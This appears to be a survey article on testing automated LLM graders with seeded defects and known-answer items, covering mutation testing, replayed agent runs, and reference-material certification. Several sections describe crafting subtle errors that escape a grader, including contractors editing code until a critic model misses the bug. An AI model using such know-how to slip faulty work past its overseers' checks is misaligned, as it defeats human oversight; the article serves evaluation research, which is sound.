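# Seeded defects and known-answer items for checking automated evaluators

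## What seeded defects and known-answer items are

A seeded defect is an error that a tester deliberately puts into a piece of work, recording its type and location. Known-answer items are a broader category that includes any test item whose correct verdict is known before the test begins, whether that verdict is "this is wrong" or "this is fine". Researchers use both to check automated graders, which are programs, now mostly large language models, that judge the output of another system. Developers rely on graders to score benchmarks and to pass or stop the work of AI agents, so they need to know how often the graders are wrong. Planting errors is one of the few ways to find out without first trusting another judge.

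*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated support desk for an online retailer. When a customer asks for a refund, the procedure requires the agent (a system that acts by calling software tools, here a fixed script) to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm that the order is eligible, pay back the authorised amount and write a reply. The tester takes a run in which the script did all of this, deletes the eligibility check and replays the rest. The refund still goes through because the payment tool, like a real one, cannot detect whether the check was made. On a full-price order, even the amount is right, and the customer gets the same reply word for word. A grader then receives the record of the run and must judge whether the run is acceptable. The tester knows without studying the record that the run is not acceptable, because the tester removed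 a required step.

The intact run is the *clean parent* of the edited one. The same deletion rule produced fifty defective runs, which form one *defect family*. The testbed has six families, including refunds of the wrong amount, runs that stop too early, and replies that promise the customer something made up. An error that an agent makes on its own is a *natural error*.

Two rates describe how a grader does. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of defective items that it flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct items that it flags. Mohammadi put 300 defective runs and 100 clean ones before several graders, built on models of 14 billion and 8 billion parameters. Three of them came out like this:

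| Grader | Defective, flagged | Defective, passed | Correct, flagged | Correct, passed | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, sees only request and reply | 184 | 116 | 33 | 67 | 184/300 = 61% | 33/100 = 33% |
| 14B model, told to check each step | 257 | 43 | 0 | 100 | 257/300 = 86% | 0/100 = 0% |
| 8B model, told to check each step | 297 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 297/300 = 99% | 100/100 = 100% |

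The 8B grader has the highest sensitivity in the table but is useless because it flags nearly everything, including correct work. The reply-only grader's 61% sensitivity is also misleading. In four of the six families, the reply is identical to the clean parent's. The grader had no evidence of the defect in those families, and it flagged defective runs exactly as often as their originals. Only the 14B model that checks each step works, and its false-alarm rate is still uncertain. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, a false-alarm rate that high would make nearly half of the grader's flags wrong.

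### Why agreement with human raters is a different test

The usual way to check a grader is to compare it with people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for instance, compares 54 language-model graders with human annotators on 1,994 samples, each annotated by three experts. The natural standard is for a grader to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

But agreement is an average over the sample, so it can stay high while the grader fails on one kind of item. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) is a benchmark of riddles from many language communities. Its graders agree with human annotators on which answers are correct at a kappa of about 0.8, close to the figure for two humans. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect.) Yet the same graders reject 25–29% of answers that are valid but different, compared with about 5% of answers that the annotators labelled simply correct.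 The graders also share about two-thirds of their errors, so adding a second grader would often not reveal the first one's errors.

Human raters also miss errors, so using their labels places, in Mohammadi's words, "the labeller under test too". In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same texts, and the F1 score between their marks, which would be 1 if the marks coincided, never rose above 0.340. Some of the disagreement may come from drawing the boundaries of the same error differently. But where one person marked an error and the other saw none, at least one was mistaken, and scoring a grader against that person's labels makes the grader's score wrong too.

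Much also depends on which items the raters see. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on graders' critiques of AI agents, annotators reviewed only runs in which a grader had flagged at least one error. This saves labour, since checking an unflagged run means doing the grader's whole job by hand. *Counsel* acknowledges that the design favours precision (whether the flags are right) over recall. If no grader flags anything in a run, no human reviews it, so any errors the graders missed there go undetected.

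Rarity is another problem. If one output in a hundred contains a severe error, raters who go through 500 outputs will see about five. A grader that approves everything would agree with them 99% of the time. Kappa would expose this, but five cases are too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity, because each catch moves the estimate by 20 percentage points. Collecting 300 severe errors, as many defects as Mohammadi planted, would take about 30,000 rated outputs.

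According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either take graders' verdicts as truth or adjust them with heuristics, such as combining several prompts, without modelling the grader's uncertainty. These pipelines lack the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, which a test with known answers measures directly, at least for the errors in the test. Human ratings still have the large advantage that they can cover errors that actually occurred.

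### Where the method comes from

Operators of SAGE, the American air-defence network of the Cold War, spent hours watching radar screens for events that almost never happened. Performance tests showed that they needed a certain number of artificial events to stay alert, so the system supplied them. Because it recorded which events were artificial, it could also estimate each operator's performance.

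Gerald Weinberg applied the practice to software in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), calling it "bebugging". A system would add random errors to a program, record their locations, and hide the record from the programmer. The rate at which the programmer found these errors would indicate the rate for the unknown ones. Weinberg was more interested in training and motivating programmers than in counting bugs. He also conceded that a program bug is harder to fake well than an aircraft on a radar screen, a problem that has not been fully solved.

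*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, credits Harlan Mills of IBM with first suggesting, in internal memoranda, that seeded bugs could be used to estimate how many real bugs a program has. The method comes from wildlife specialists, who estimate a fish population from how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. Mills would plant bugs, see what share of them a tester finds, and divide the number of real bugs found by that share. The report's simplest model assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find, which, according to the report, "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland". Any debugger will find some bugs, while others are consistently hard to find. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) says that artificial errors are generally much easier to find than the ones a program already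 has.

Mutation testing was an attempt to do better by planting faults systematically. Richard Lipton proposed it in a student paper in 1971. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) introduced it to working programmers in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. They also claimed that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones, which is known as the coupling effect.

A *mutation operator* is a rule that makes one kind of small change to a program, such as replacing "and" with "or" in a condition. Each application of the rule yields a *mutant*. The tester runs the same tests on the mutant and on the original, and if any test makes their outputs differ, the tests have *killed* the mutant. Some changes make no difference to any output. No test can kill these *equivalent mutants*, so they drop out of the count. The *mutation score*, in the form that Zhu and colleagues give, is

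S = D / (M − E)

where D is the number of dead mutants, M the number of all mutants and E the number of equivalent ones. If an operator produces 200 mutants, of which 10 are equivalent, and the tests kill 171, the score is 171/190, or 90%.

The changes are small because of an assumption about how people make mistakes. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state that a competent programmer who gets a program wrong still gets it nearly right, so the alternatives worth ruling out are programs close to the one at hand. This assumption may not hold for AI agents. Mohammadi notes that each planted fault on the support desk breaks one rule at one step, while failures in real runs cascade.

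Mutation testing carries over almost unchanged to graders. The clean parent corresponds to the original program, the defective copy to the mutant, and sensitivity to the mutation score. Tests kill a mutant only when its output differs from the original's, so every kill is a real detection. A grader, however, usually sees one item without the original and can flag it for no good reason. Testing a grader therefore requires measuring its false-alarm rate as well as its sensitivity, whereas the mutation score is enough for software tests.

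Laboratories check their instruments in a similar way. A chemist who doubts an instrument's readings of lead in drinking water can buy a reference material, a sample whose lead content a standards body has measured and certified with a stated uncertainty. The chemist measures the sample like any other and compares the reading with the certified value. If the two differ by more than the uncertainties allow, something is wrong with the instrument or the way the chemist uses it. A known-answer item does the same job for a grader, although it usually carries only a label, "defective" or "correct", with no uncertainty attached. A reference material is a fair check only if the instrument responds to it as it does to real water, a property that laboratories call commutability, and the same caution applies to known-answer items.

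### From planted errors to all the others

If a grader catches 90% of the planted errors in such a test, the tester infers that it also catches about 90% of naturally occurring errors. A developer who lets the grader approve an agent's work unattended depends on the rate for naturally occurring errors, which the test does not measure directly.

The step holds only if several conditions are met. The planted errors must really be errors, and the clean items must really be clean. When the grader flags a planted error, it must be responding to that error, and the sample must be large enough that 90% is more than luck. The grader must also treat test items as it treats ordinary work, which it may not do if it can recognise a test or if its developers tuned it on the same defect families. The hardest condition to meet is that the planted errors resemble natural ones, both in the mix of families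 and in how hard the errors within each family are to spot.

That last condition can be written in symbols. For each family of errors, let p be its share of the planted errors and s the grader's sensitivity to them, and let q be its share of the natural errors and t the grader's sensitivity to those. The test measures the sum of p × s over all families. Performance in deployment depends on the sum of q × t, which may include families that nobody thought to plant. The two sums are certain to agree only if p = q and s = t for every family; otherwise, they can agree only by chance.

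The step-checking 14B grader's overall catch rate depends heavily on the mix of errors. It catches every error in four families, 96% of early stops and 18% of invented promises. Its average is 86% because the test design gives all six families equal weight. If half of all natural errors were invented promises and the rest were spread evenly over the other five families, the same grader, with the same catch rate for each family, would catch about 59%.

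A grader's sensitivity can also differ between planted and natural errors of the same family. Mohammadi also let a language model drive the agent for 60 runs, and a rule-based checker found errors in 13 of them, all early stops. In a rerun with the same instructions, the step-checking grader flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops but only 6 of these 13. In every planted early stop, the agent sent the customer the same message saying that it was looking into the matter. In the seven natural ones that the grader passed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and then sent a reply that reads as if everything were settled, a variant that the planting program never produced. The figure of 6 of 13 is rough because the sample is small, the same model both drove the agent and graded it, and the checker cannot detect two of the six error families.

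## How defects are planted

Testers make defects in four ways. They apply a fixed rule to a correct item, change one action in an agent's record and rerun what follows, ask a language model to write an error, or pay people to write errors while checking them against a working grader. Each method tends to produce its own kind of error, so the same grader's measured sensitivity can vary widely depending on the method.

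A short engineering calculation can go through all four. An engineer wants to know how much water an open rectangular channel carries when the channel is 4.8 m wide and the water is 1.35 m deep.

1. Area of the flow: A = 4.8 × 1.35 = 6.48 m²
2. Wetted perimeter, the length of bed and walls that the water touches: P = 4.8 + 2 × 1.35 = 7.5 m
3. Hydraulic radius: R = A/P = 0.864 m
4. Discharge by Manning's equation, with slope S = 0.001 and roughness n = 0.015: Q = (1/n) × A × R^(2/3) × S^(1/2) = 12.39 m³/s
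5. Check: the velocity, Q/A = 1.91 m/s, is below the 2 m/s that the lining tolerates.

The channel's area, perimeter and radius come from *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems with worked solutions. The other figures are illustrative.

### Fixed rules

A mutation operator works on text much as it does on code. The input is a correct item in which a program can find the separate elements, such as steps, numbers, signs and units. The program picks one element, applies its rule, and logs what it changed and where. Four common rules do the following to the channel:

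| Rule | Change | Discharge after recomputing |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a step | The velocity check disappears | 12.39 m³/s, as before |
| Swap two quantities | R = P/A = 1.157 m | 15.06 m³/s |
| Rescale a number | Slope of 0.01 instead of 0.001 | 39.19 m³/s |
| Reverse a sign | P = 4.8 − 2.7 = 2.1 m | 28.95 m³/s |

Defects made by rule take almost no effort to produce, and the tester always knows their type, but the rule applies regardless of context. Multiplying the slope by ten, for example, gives a velocity of 6 m/s, three times what the lining tolerates, and a grader can reject that value without finding the error.

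The tester must also decide whether to recompute the lines after the defect. If the tester carries the swapped radius through to the answer, the lines are consistent with each other, and only a grader that checks the formula for R can catch the defect. If step 3 gives 1.157 but step 4 still uses 0.864, a grader can catch the defect by comparing the two lines, which requires no knowledge of hydraulics.

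Gull and colleagues used both versions to test the experts who certified their problem templates (short programs that each generate a problem and its solution). They wrote one error into each of 20 real templates. In 15, a wrong constant, unit conversion or sign ran through the computation, the printed steps and the answer. In the other five, a single printed result was wrong. Each expert reviewed four of these among 30 genuine templates, knowing that some were planted but not which ones. The experts rejected the defective template in all 60 readings. They had also solved one instance of each problem by hand before seeing the printed solution, which makes a wrong answer hard to miss.

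### Misstated rules behind correct answers

The same team planted another 120 defects to test whether language-model graders notice a wrong principle when the final answer is correct, because natural errors of this kind were too rare. Experts had labelled every step in 300 model-written solutions and found 178 incorrect steps in solutions with correct final answers. Of these, 175 were calculation slips, so at most three involved a wrong principle.

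Gull and colleagues took 120 clean solutions and put one defect in each. Sixty defects were one-digit slips in a displayed intermediate value, such as 0.884 instead of 0.864. The other 60 misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any digits. One of these, in a problem about a channel, was "R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m". The formula should be R = A / P, but the division and the answer are right.

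Each grader received the step with the planted defect and, in a separate call, the original step. A catch counted only if the grader flagged the defective version and not the original.

| Grader | Misstated rules caught | One-digit slips caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 (33%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 (13%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 (31%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
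| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 (37%) | 52 of 60 (87%) |

MiMo has a smaller total because some of its calls returned nothing. No grader flagged an untouched step. The benchmark's deterministic checks, which compare numbers and redo arithmetic, caught none of the 60 misstated rules, as expected, since no number was wrong.

The low figures for misstated rules need careful interpretation. A human marker might well take P/A for a typing error, since the division that follows is correct. The graders could also label a step "Other" instead of an error, and counting those labels raises the highest number caught to 33 of 60. An engineer who believed that R = P/A would usually go on to compute 1.157. These 60 defects therefore test the narrow ability to check a stated rule against the calculation that follows it.

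### Editing an agent's record and replaying it

An agent's record contains tool outputs as well as the agent's own words, and the tester cannot rewrite one without also changing the other. Suppose an agent working on the channel problem calls a calculator tool with 6.48 / 7.5. If the tester changes only the call, to 7.5 / 6.48, the record shows the calculator returning 0.864 for a division that gives 1.157. A grader might flag the impossible output without noticing the wrong formula.

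Replay avoids this. It requires a clean record and a working copy of the agent's environment. The tester restores the environment to its state just before the chosen step, changes one tool call, executes it, and reruns the remaining calls with the resulting values, so every tool output is genuine. The calculator returns 1.157, the next call uses that number, and the record ends at 15.06 m³/s.

The later steps can cause trouble, though. The new velocity is 2.32 m/s, above the limit. If a fixed script plays the agent, it will still report that the velocity is acceptable, which adds a second defect that the tester did not plan. If a live model plays the agent, it may detect the high velocity and correct the formula, leaving a clumsy run with a correct result. Mohammadi's support desk avoids both problems because skipping the eligibility check doesn't change the scripted steps that follow. Replay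 works best for faults like this that the tools accept without an error message, such as skipped checks, wrong arguments and actions in the wrong order. It also needs an environment that the tester can reset, because a real payment or email cannot be unsent.

### Defects written by a language model

In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared rule-based and model-written mutants of Java programs with 851 known real bugs. Of the mutants from Major, a rule-based tool, 97.6% compiled, none were duplicates and 2.0% were equivalent to the original. For GPT-4o, 76.4% compiled, 7.8% were duplicates and 3.1% were equivalent. The language models produced more varied mutants. Major's mutants introduced only two kinds of syntax element that the original code lacked, while the most varied model-written sets introduced 49.

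In a follow-up by much of the same team, *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) steer the model with examples. For each piece of code, their system retrieves similar cases from 130,000 real bugs and their fixes, and the model imitates them. In one case the retrieved fix had replaced a column setting with a row setting, and the model wrote a mutant that counts a dataset's columns where the program should count its rows. A rule that swaps arithmetic operators could not have produced this mutant, because nothing in the syntax connects the two counting functions.

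For the channel, a model might write that the water fills a four-sided cross-section, so P = 2 × (4.8 + 1.35) = 12.3 m, and carry the result through to a discharge of 8.91 m³/s. The mistake is counting the top surface, which touches air rather than a wall. The error has a plausible justification and fits the surrounding text, and nobody had to write a rule for it in advance.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 623 machine-learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference. A model listed each paper's main falsifiable claims. For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages to introduce an error that undermines the claim. The model was instructed to create a conceptual flaw that fits its context and that a reader can detect from the paper alone. A fresh copy of the same model removed errors that it judged invalid or too easy. In a stricter second filter, the model was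 told that a claim had been broken and searched the altered paper for the error. The pipeline discarded every error that the model found.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each went through this process separately. After all the filters, 39% of Gemini's 4,025 errors survived, but only 7% of GPT-5's 9,154. Xi and colleagues then dropped papers that no longer compiled and kept one error per paper, which left 713. (In samples of 59 from each writer, they judged 90% of Gemini's errors and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid.)

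Five models then read the altered papers as PDFs and returned up to ten suspect passages each, the most serious first. GPT-5 did best. It located 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses and 9.0% with one. These figures describe models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The comparison between writers is of more lasting interest:

| Model searching, ten guesses | Errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors written by GPT-5 |
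|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% |

Every model found fewer of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's. Xi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may write harder errors, or that Gemini may have let more easy ones through its own filter. The survival rates fit the second explanation, since Gemini is the weakest model in the table at finding errors and discarded far less, but they do not rule out the first.

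Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested systems that write peer reviews by planting a simpler kind of error, contradictions, in papers. They first had a model rewrite the paragraph around a randomly chosen sentence. Some of the resulting errors contradicted a claim in the abstract and others a minor implementation detail, and it made little sense to count these equally. So they had Gemini 2.5 Pro map each paper as a graph that connects its claims, evidence and methods. The pipeline picks one point at each distance from a main claim and makes a separate copy of the paper with a contradiction there. This produced 1,164 contradictions from 257 papers, with distance used as a proxy for severity.

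Review systems caught fewer of the distant contradictions, and Teo and colleagues regard this as support for the measure. The result may only show that distant contradictions are harder to find. Papers repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a contradiction of a main claim conflicts with more of the text.

Model-written errors can also stand out from the surrounding text. Teo and colleagues had human raters read 50 of the contradictions. The raters found that 34% did not flow coherently from sentence to sentence and that 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. With only 50 items, the 34% figure could be from about 22% to 48% in the full set. Some incoherence is unavoidable, because a sentence that contradicts its neighbours reads badly no matter who wrote it. But if awkward writing draws a grader's attention to the error, the grader's score will overstate its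 ability to follow the argument.

### Defects written by people against a live grader

OpenAI took the most labour-intensive route. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Most of its training data came from a procedure that they call tampering:

1. A contractor receives a programming question and the code that ChatGPT wrote in reply.
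2. The contractor edits the code to introduce a subtle bug.
3. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
4. The contractor runs a critic model on the altered code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
5. The same contractor rates several critiques of the altered code, including whether each one found the bug.

McAleese and colleagues planted bugs in answers, rather than only collecting critiques of unaltered ones, to give the contractors judging the critiques something definite to look for. Many unaltered answers contain no serious bug. When one does, contractors may not notice the bug if the critique misses it, and they may be unable to verify a critique's obscure claims. Style also influences which critiques they prefer.

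For the channel problem, a contractor might first try R = P/A, which the critic catches all three times. The contractor might then change the exponent in Manning's equation from 2/3 to 3/4, an error that Gull and colleagues also planted in one of their templates. The discharge becomes 12.24 m³/s, about 1% too low, and the solution still looks ordinary. The contractor keeps this defect if the critic misses it even once.

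The one-in-three rule is a mild filter. If the critic catches a bug with probability c on each independent run, the bug qualifies with probability 1 − c³, so one caught 90% of the time still qualifies 27% of the time. OpenAI also did not strictly enforce the rule. McAleese and colleagues nevertheless report that working against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. The contractors could learn from each failed attempt, which would not be possible if a filter only discarded finished errors.

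A defect planted by hand is typically a subtle, severe bug in realistic code, but it is designed to escape notice, and models' mistakes do not arise that way.

### What the tester settles in advance

The overall figure depends on the mix of defect types here, as it did on Mohammadi's support desk. Pooling the 120 defects of Gull and colleagues would give GPT-5 a sensitivity of 53%, even though it caught 33% of misstated rules and 72% of slips.

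A defect's severity depends on the item as well as the change. The wrong exponent changes the discharge by only 1% in the example because the hydraulic radius is close to 1 m. In a channel with a radius of 3 m, it would overstate the discharge by almost 10%, and at exactly 1 m it would have no effect on the result. A tester who records only "wrong exponent" therefore leaves out how severe the error is. The two sets of altered papers also differ in severity, since Xi and colleagues wanted only errors that invalidate a claim, while Teo and colleagues deliberately included minor ones.

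Most of these tests put one defect in each item, so that a catch has only one possible cause. Natural failures can cascade, and work with several defects can be easier to reject. If a grader catches each of three independent defects with probability 50%, it will catch at least one 87.5% of the time. A single-defect test would then understate how often the grader rejects bad work, even if it measured the catch rate per defect correctly.

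A planted defect can add something wrong or leave out something necessary. The errors in the altered papers are passages that a grader can quote, and Xi and colleagues score a grader by whether it quotes them. In the channel solution without its velocity check, as in Mohammadi's refund runs without the eligibility check, every remaining line is correct, so the grader has no error to quote and has to know what should have been there. A high score on altered passages is therefore weak evidence that a grader will notice missing steps.

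### Defects kept because one grader missed them

Subtlety is harder to specify in advance because it depends on the reader. If the tester uses a grader to pick the subtle defects, the resulting set is hard for that grader in particular.

In a hypothetical example, two graders, A and B, each have a sensitivity of 60% on a large pool of defects. A catches half of the defects 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. B has the same two rates, but a quarter of A's easy defects are hard for B, and a quarter of A's hard ones are easy for B. The tester applies the one-in-three rule with A as the critic, and about 27% of A's easy defects and 97% of its hard ones survive. On fresh runs over the surviving set, A catches 43% and B catches 52%, so a reader who saw only these results would wrongly conclude that B is the better grader.

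A stricter rule, which keeps a defect only if A misses it on a single run, has a simple general result:

A's new sensitivity = m − v / (1 − m)

B's new sensitivity = m − c / (1 − m)

Here m is both graders' sensitivity on the full pool, v is the variance of A's catch probability across defects, and c is the covariance between A's and B's catch probabilities. In the example, v is 0.09 and c is 0.045, so A's sensitivity falls to 37.5% and B's to 48.8%. If both graders' catch probabilities have the same variance, c cannot exceed v, and it equals v only when exactly the same defects are hard for both. Otherwise, the filter lowers A's sensitivity more than B's. If the defects' difficulty for A is unrelated to their difficulty for B, c is zero and B's sensitivity does not change.

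The study by Xi and colleagues allows a rough check, because each model that wrote errors also filtered them. If filtering mainly lowered the score of the model that did it, GPT-5's score should drop more than the other models' scores between Gemini's errors and GPT-5's, and Gemini's should drop less. GPT-5's score on its own errors is 70% of its score on Gemini's, close to the 72% for DeepSeek and 74% for Grok. Gemini's ratio is 58%, the lowest of the five, which is the opposite of the prediction. These results show no clear extra penalty, but the test is weak. During filtering, the models read the papers' source files and knew that someone had broken a claim, while in the final test they read PDFs without that information. A model may also recognise its own style of error, which would offset the penalty. Xi and colleagues exclude all cases in which a model searched for its own errors from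 their overall ranking.

OpenAI replaced the critic twice while contractors were still collecting bugs for its set. As a result, much of the data is hard for ChatGPT and much is hard for an early CriticGPT. To compare graders on such a set, a tester needs a record of which critic was used to screen each bug, and preferably also the bugs that the critic caught every time.

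## How the right answer is certified

A tester who deletes a step or swaps two quantities knows exactly what changed, but needs separate evidence that the original item was right and that the altered one is wrong. If the altered item is still right, a grader that accepts it will be wrongly scored as missing an error. A grader that flags a real error in the original will likewise be scored as raising a false alarm.

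### From construction to a single label

The strongest evidence for a label is how the tester made the item, as with the eligibility check deleted on Mohammadi's support desk. Doubt can remain about the standard used to judge the item. The edited run is faulty only because the refund procedure requires the check, so a mistake in the procedure would carry over to every label. The channel calculation has the same weakness. Deleting its velocity check would leave a gap if the assignment asked whether the lining would hold, but the engineer only wanted to know how much water the channel carries, so the shorter solution is still correct.

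A computed answer is nearly as strong. A program that takes the channel's width, depth, slope and roughness and returns 12.39 m³/s can check any numerical answer to that problem, provided it uses the right formula.

Mathematicians can certify an answer with Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a program checks every step. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, presents a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. A solution counts only if it is a Lean proof or disproof that passes the checker, so people don't have to read the proofs. However, each problem must first be translated into Lean, and a valid proof of a mistranslated problem also passes. Fifty of the translations came from an existing Google project. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18 and says these may contain errors. It also says that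 Lean surely has bugs, but it expects very few false proofs to pass.

The larger obstacle is the effort of writing a formal proof. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that the prose version could cite.

Most program checks are weaker than a proof. A software test runs the submitted code on a few inputs and compares the results with what the test's author expected. Passing shows only that the code behaves as expected on those inputs. Correct code can fail if the author expected something other than what the task asked for.

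When no program can check an answer, testers rely on experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts either validated each solution or marked its specific errors. For some of the datasets, models inserted the flaws on request, and experts reviewed and sometimes improved or rewrote them. Because the annotations identify the error, a tester can check whether a grader rejected a solution for the right reason. The experts also did better than the best models of the time on some of these tasks, which is a good reason to trust their verdicts there. However, a solution with one marked error may still contain others that the expert did not mark.

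Recchia and colleagues describe a trade-off across the field between how clear the right answer is and how closely the task resembles the work people most need help checking. Earlier research on critique models used synthetic tasks such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, which have clear answers but are much simpler than that work.

A single person's label is the weakest evidence in common use. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) did not use crowdworkers for *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, because earlier research had found that crowdworkers disagree with experts about question quality 25% of the time. If the experts are right in all those cases, one crowdworker's label is wrong 25% of the time, and a majority vote of three is wrong about 16% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. If the same ambiguous sentence misleads all three,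 they will agree on the wrong answer.

### What laboratories require of a reference material

Laboratories have had to define what makes a known answer trustworthy. *SRM Definitions*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a reference material as one that is sufficiently homogeneous and stable in the relevant property and fit for its intended use. A *certified* reference material also has a certificate that gives a value and its uncertainty and confirms that the producer followed the procedures needed for validity and traceability. ISO 17034, *General requirements for the competence of reference material producers* (2016), sets out what producers must do, and ISO 33405 (2024), the successor to ISO Guide 35, gives guidance on how to do it.

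Each requirement has some counterpart for text:

| Requirement | Lead in drinking water | A set of planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned value | A concentration | "Defective" or "correct", with the defect's type and place |
| Uncertainty | A range around the concentration | The probability that the label is wrong |
| Homogeneity | Every bottle in the batch has the same concentration | Every item that the rule produced is really defective |
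| Stability | The concentration holds until the expiry date | The label stays right when a policy or software version changes |
| Traceability | A documented chain of comparisons back to a measurement standard | A record of the parent, the edit and the people who checked them |

For text, homogeneity means that a label is correct for every item made by the same rule. Copies of one item are identical, so there is no bottle-to-bottle variation. But when one deletion rule produces fifty runs, all fifty get the label "defective", and some may not be defective.

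Test sets fail to meet the uncertainty requirement more often than any other. JCGM's *certified reference material*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, extends this requirement to properties such as identity and sequence, which, like labels, are not numbers and cannot have a range around them. ISO 33406, *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024), covers ways to express confidence in such values, including likelihood ratios and an upper limit on the share of units in a batch that do not comply. The maker of a test set could estimate a similar limit by reviewing a random sample of each defect family. If all 60 items in a sample turn out to be really defective, the share of items in the family that are not is probably below 5%.

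ISO 33406 also allows a producer to assign a value by provenance. For example, a producer can label a sample as horse meat by documenting which animal it came from, whatever a later test finds. This is the same reasoning as truth by construction, and it depends just as much on good records.

In both fields, the producer vouches for its own product. IUPAC's *reference material certification*, an entry in the chemists' standard glossary, calls certification a "first-party attestation". ISO 17034 makes this attestation more credible by setting requirements for the producer's competence. Makers of test sets are less strict. Of the 39 multiple-choice datasets that Balepur and colleagues surveyed, 23% report no quality control.

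### Known-answer tests in cryptography

An encryption standard fixes every bit of the output for a given key and message, so there is no uncertainty about the right answer. A known-answer test gives a program a key and a message and compares its output with the published value. A single wrong bit means failure. NIST and the Canadian government set up a validation programme that uses such tests in 1995, and NIST has run it since.

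Even so, a program can pass without being correct. In principle it could store the answers in a table, since NIST publishes the known-answer values. A program that computes its answers can also pass with serious faults. For example, the older cipher Triple-DES encrypts a message with one key, decrypts the result with a second and encrypts it again with a third. If all three keys are the same, the decryption cancels the first encryption, leaving the simpler cipher DES. NIST (2015) explains that the known-answer values for Triple-DES are based on those for DES and therefore need three identical keys. A program that mixes up the order of the keys will still pass, and only a test with different keys could reveal the mistake.

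The test also conflicts with the standard. The standard forbids using three identical keys, but a program must be able to accept them to take the test. NIST says this prohibition is "not testable at the algorithm level" but still applies.

The programme therefore supplements known answers with messages several blocks long and Monte Carlo tests, which are meant to exercise the whole implementation. A set of known-answer items for a grader has the same limitation. Correct labels make each result trustworthy, but a grader can get every item right and still fail at something none of them tests.

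### Two ways for a planted item to be wrong

An equivalent mutant is a seeded change that introduces no defect. Balepur and colleagues found an example in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose makers had a language model write additional choices that were meant to be wrong, to make the questions harder. Some of these choices were right, which left questions with more than one correct answer. A grader that correctly accepts such a choice is marked wrong under the answer key.

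No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant of a program. With text, the tester must also decide what the grader is supposed to judge. An item from Gull and colleagues misstates the formula for the hydraulic radius but then gives the right number. The item is defective if the grader must judge every step, but if only the final answer matters, the change is harmless and the item is an equivalent mutant.

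The parent may also have been defective from the start. Its "correct" label is then false, and a grader that finds the error is marked as having raised a false alarm. The altered copy is still defective, but the grader may flag it because of the old error and get credit for a planted error it never noticed.

The damage from equivalent mutants is easy to calculate. Let q be the share of "defective" items that are in fact sound, S the grader's true sensitivity and F its false-alarm rate. The grader flags a share S of the real defects, which make up 1 − q of the items, and a share F of the sound ones, which make up q:

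observed sensitivity = (1 − q)S + qF

With S = 0.95, F = 0.05 and q = 0.10, this is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. The grader appears to miss 14% of defects but actually misses 5%. A perfect grader would score only 0.90. Judging by Xi and colleagues' validity checks, q was roughly 0.10 for the errors that Gemini wrote into papers and 0.03 for those that GPT-5 wrote.

Bad items can also reverse a ranking. The loss is q(S − F), so a grader that flags a lot of correct work loses less. On the same set, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40 would score 0.877, above the much better grader's 0.86.

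Defective parents distort the false-alarm rate in the same way. If a share r of the "correct" items contain an error, and the grader catches a share T of these errors, then

observed false-alarm rate = (1 − r)F + rT

T is probably lower than S, because whoever verified the parents has already missed these errors. But even with T = 0.5, r = 0.10 and F = 0.05, the observed rate is 0.095, almost twice the true rate of 0.05.

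Both formulas assume that a mislabelled item is otherwise typical of its true kind. That may not hold, since an equivalent mutant can look odd enough that the evaluator flags it.

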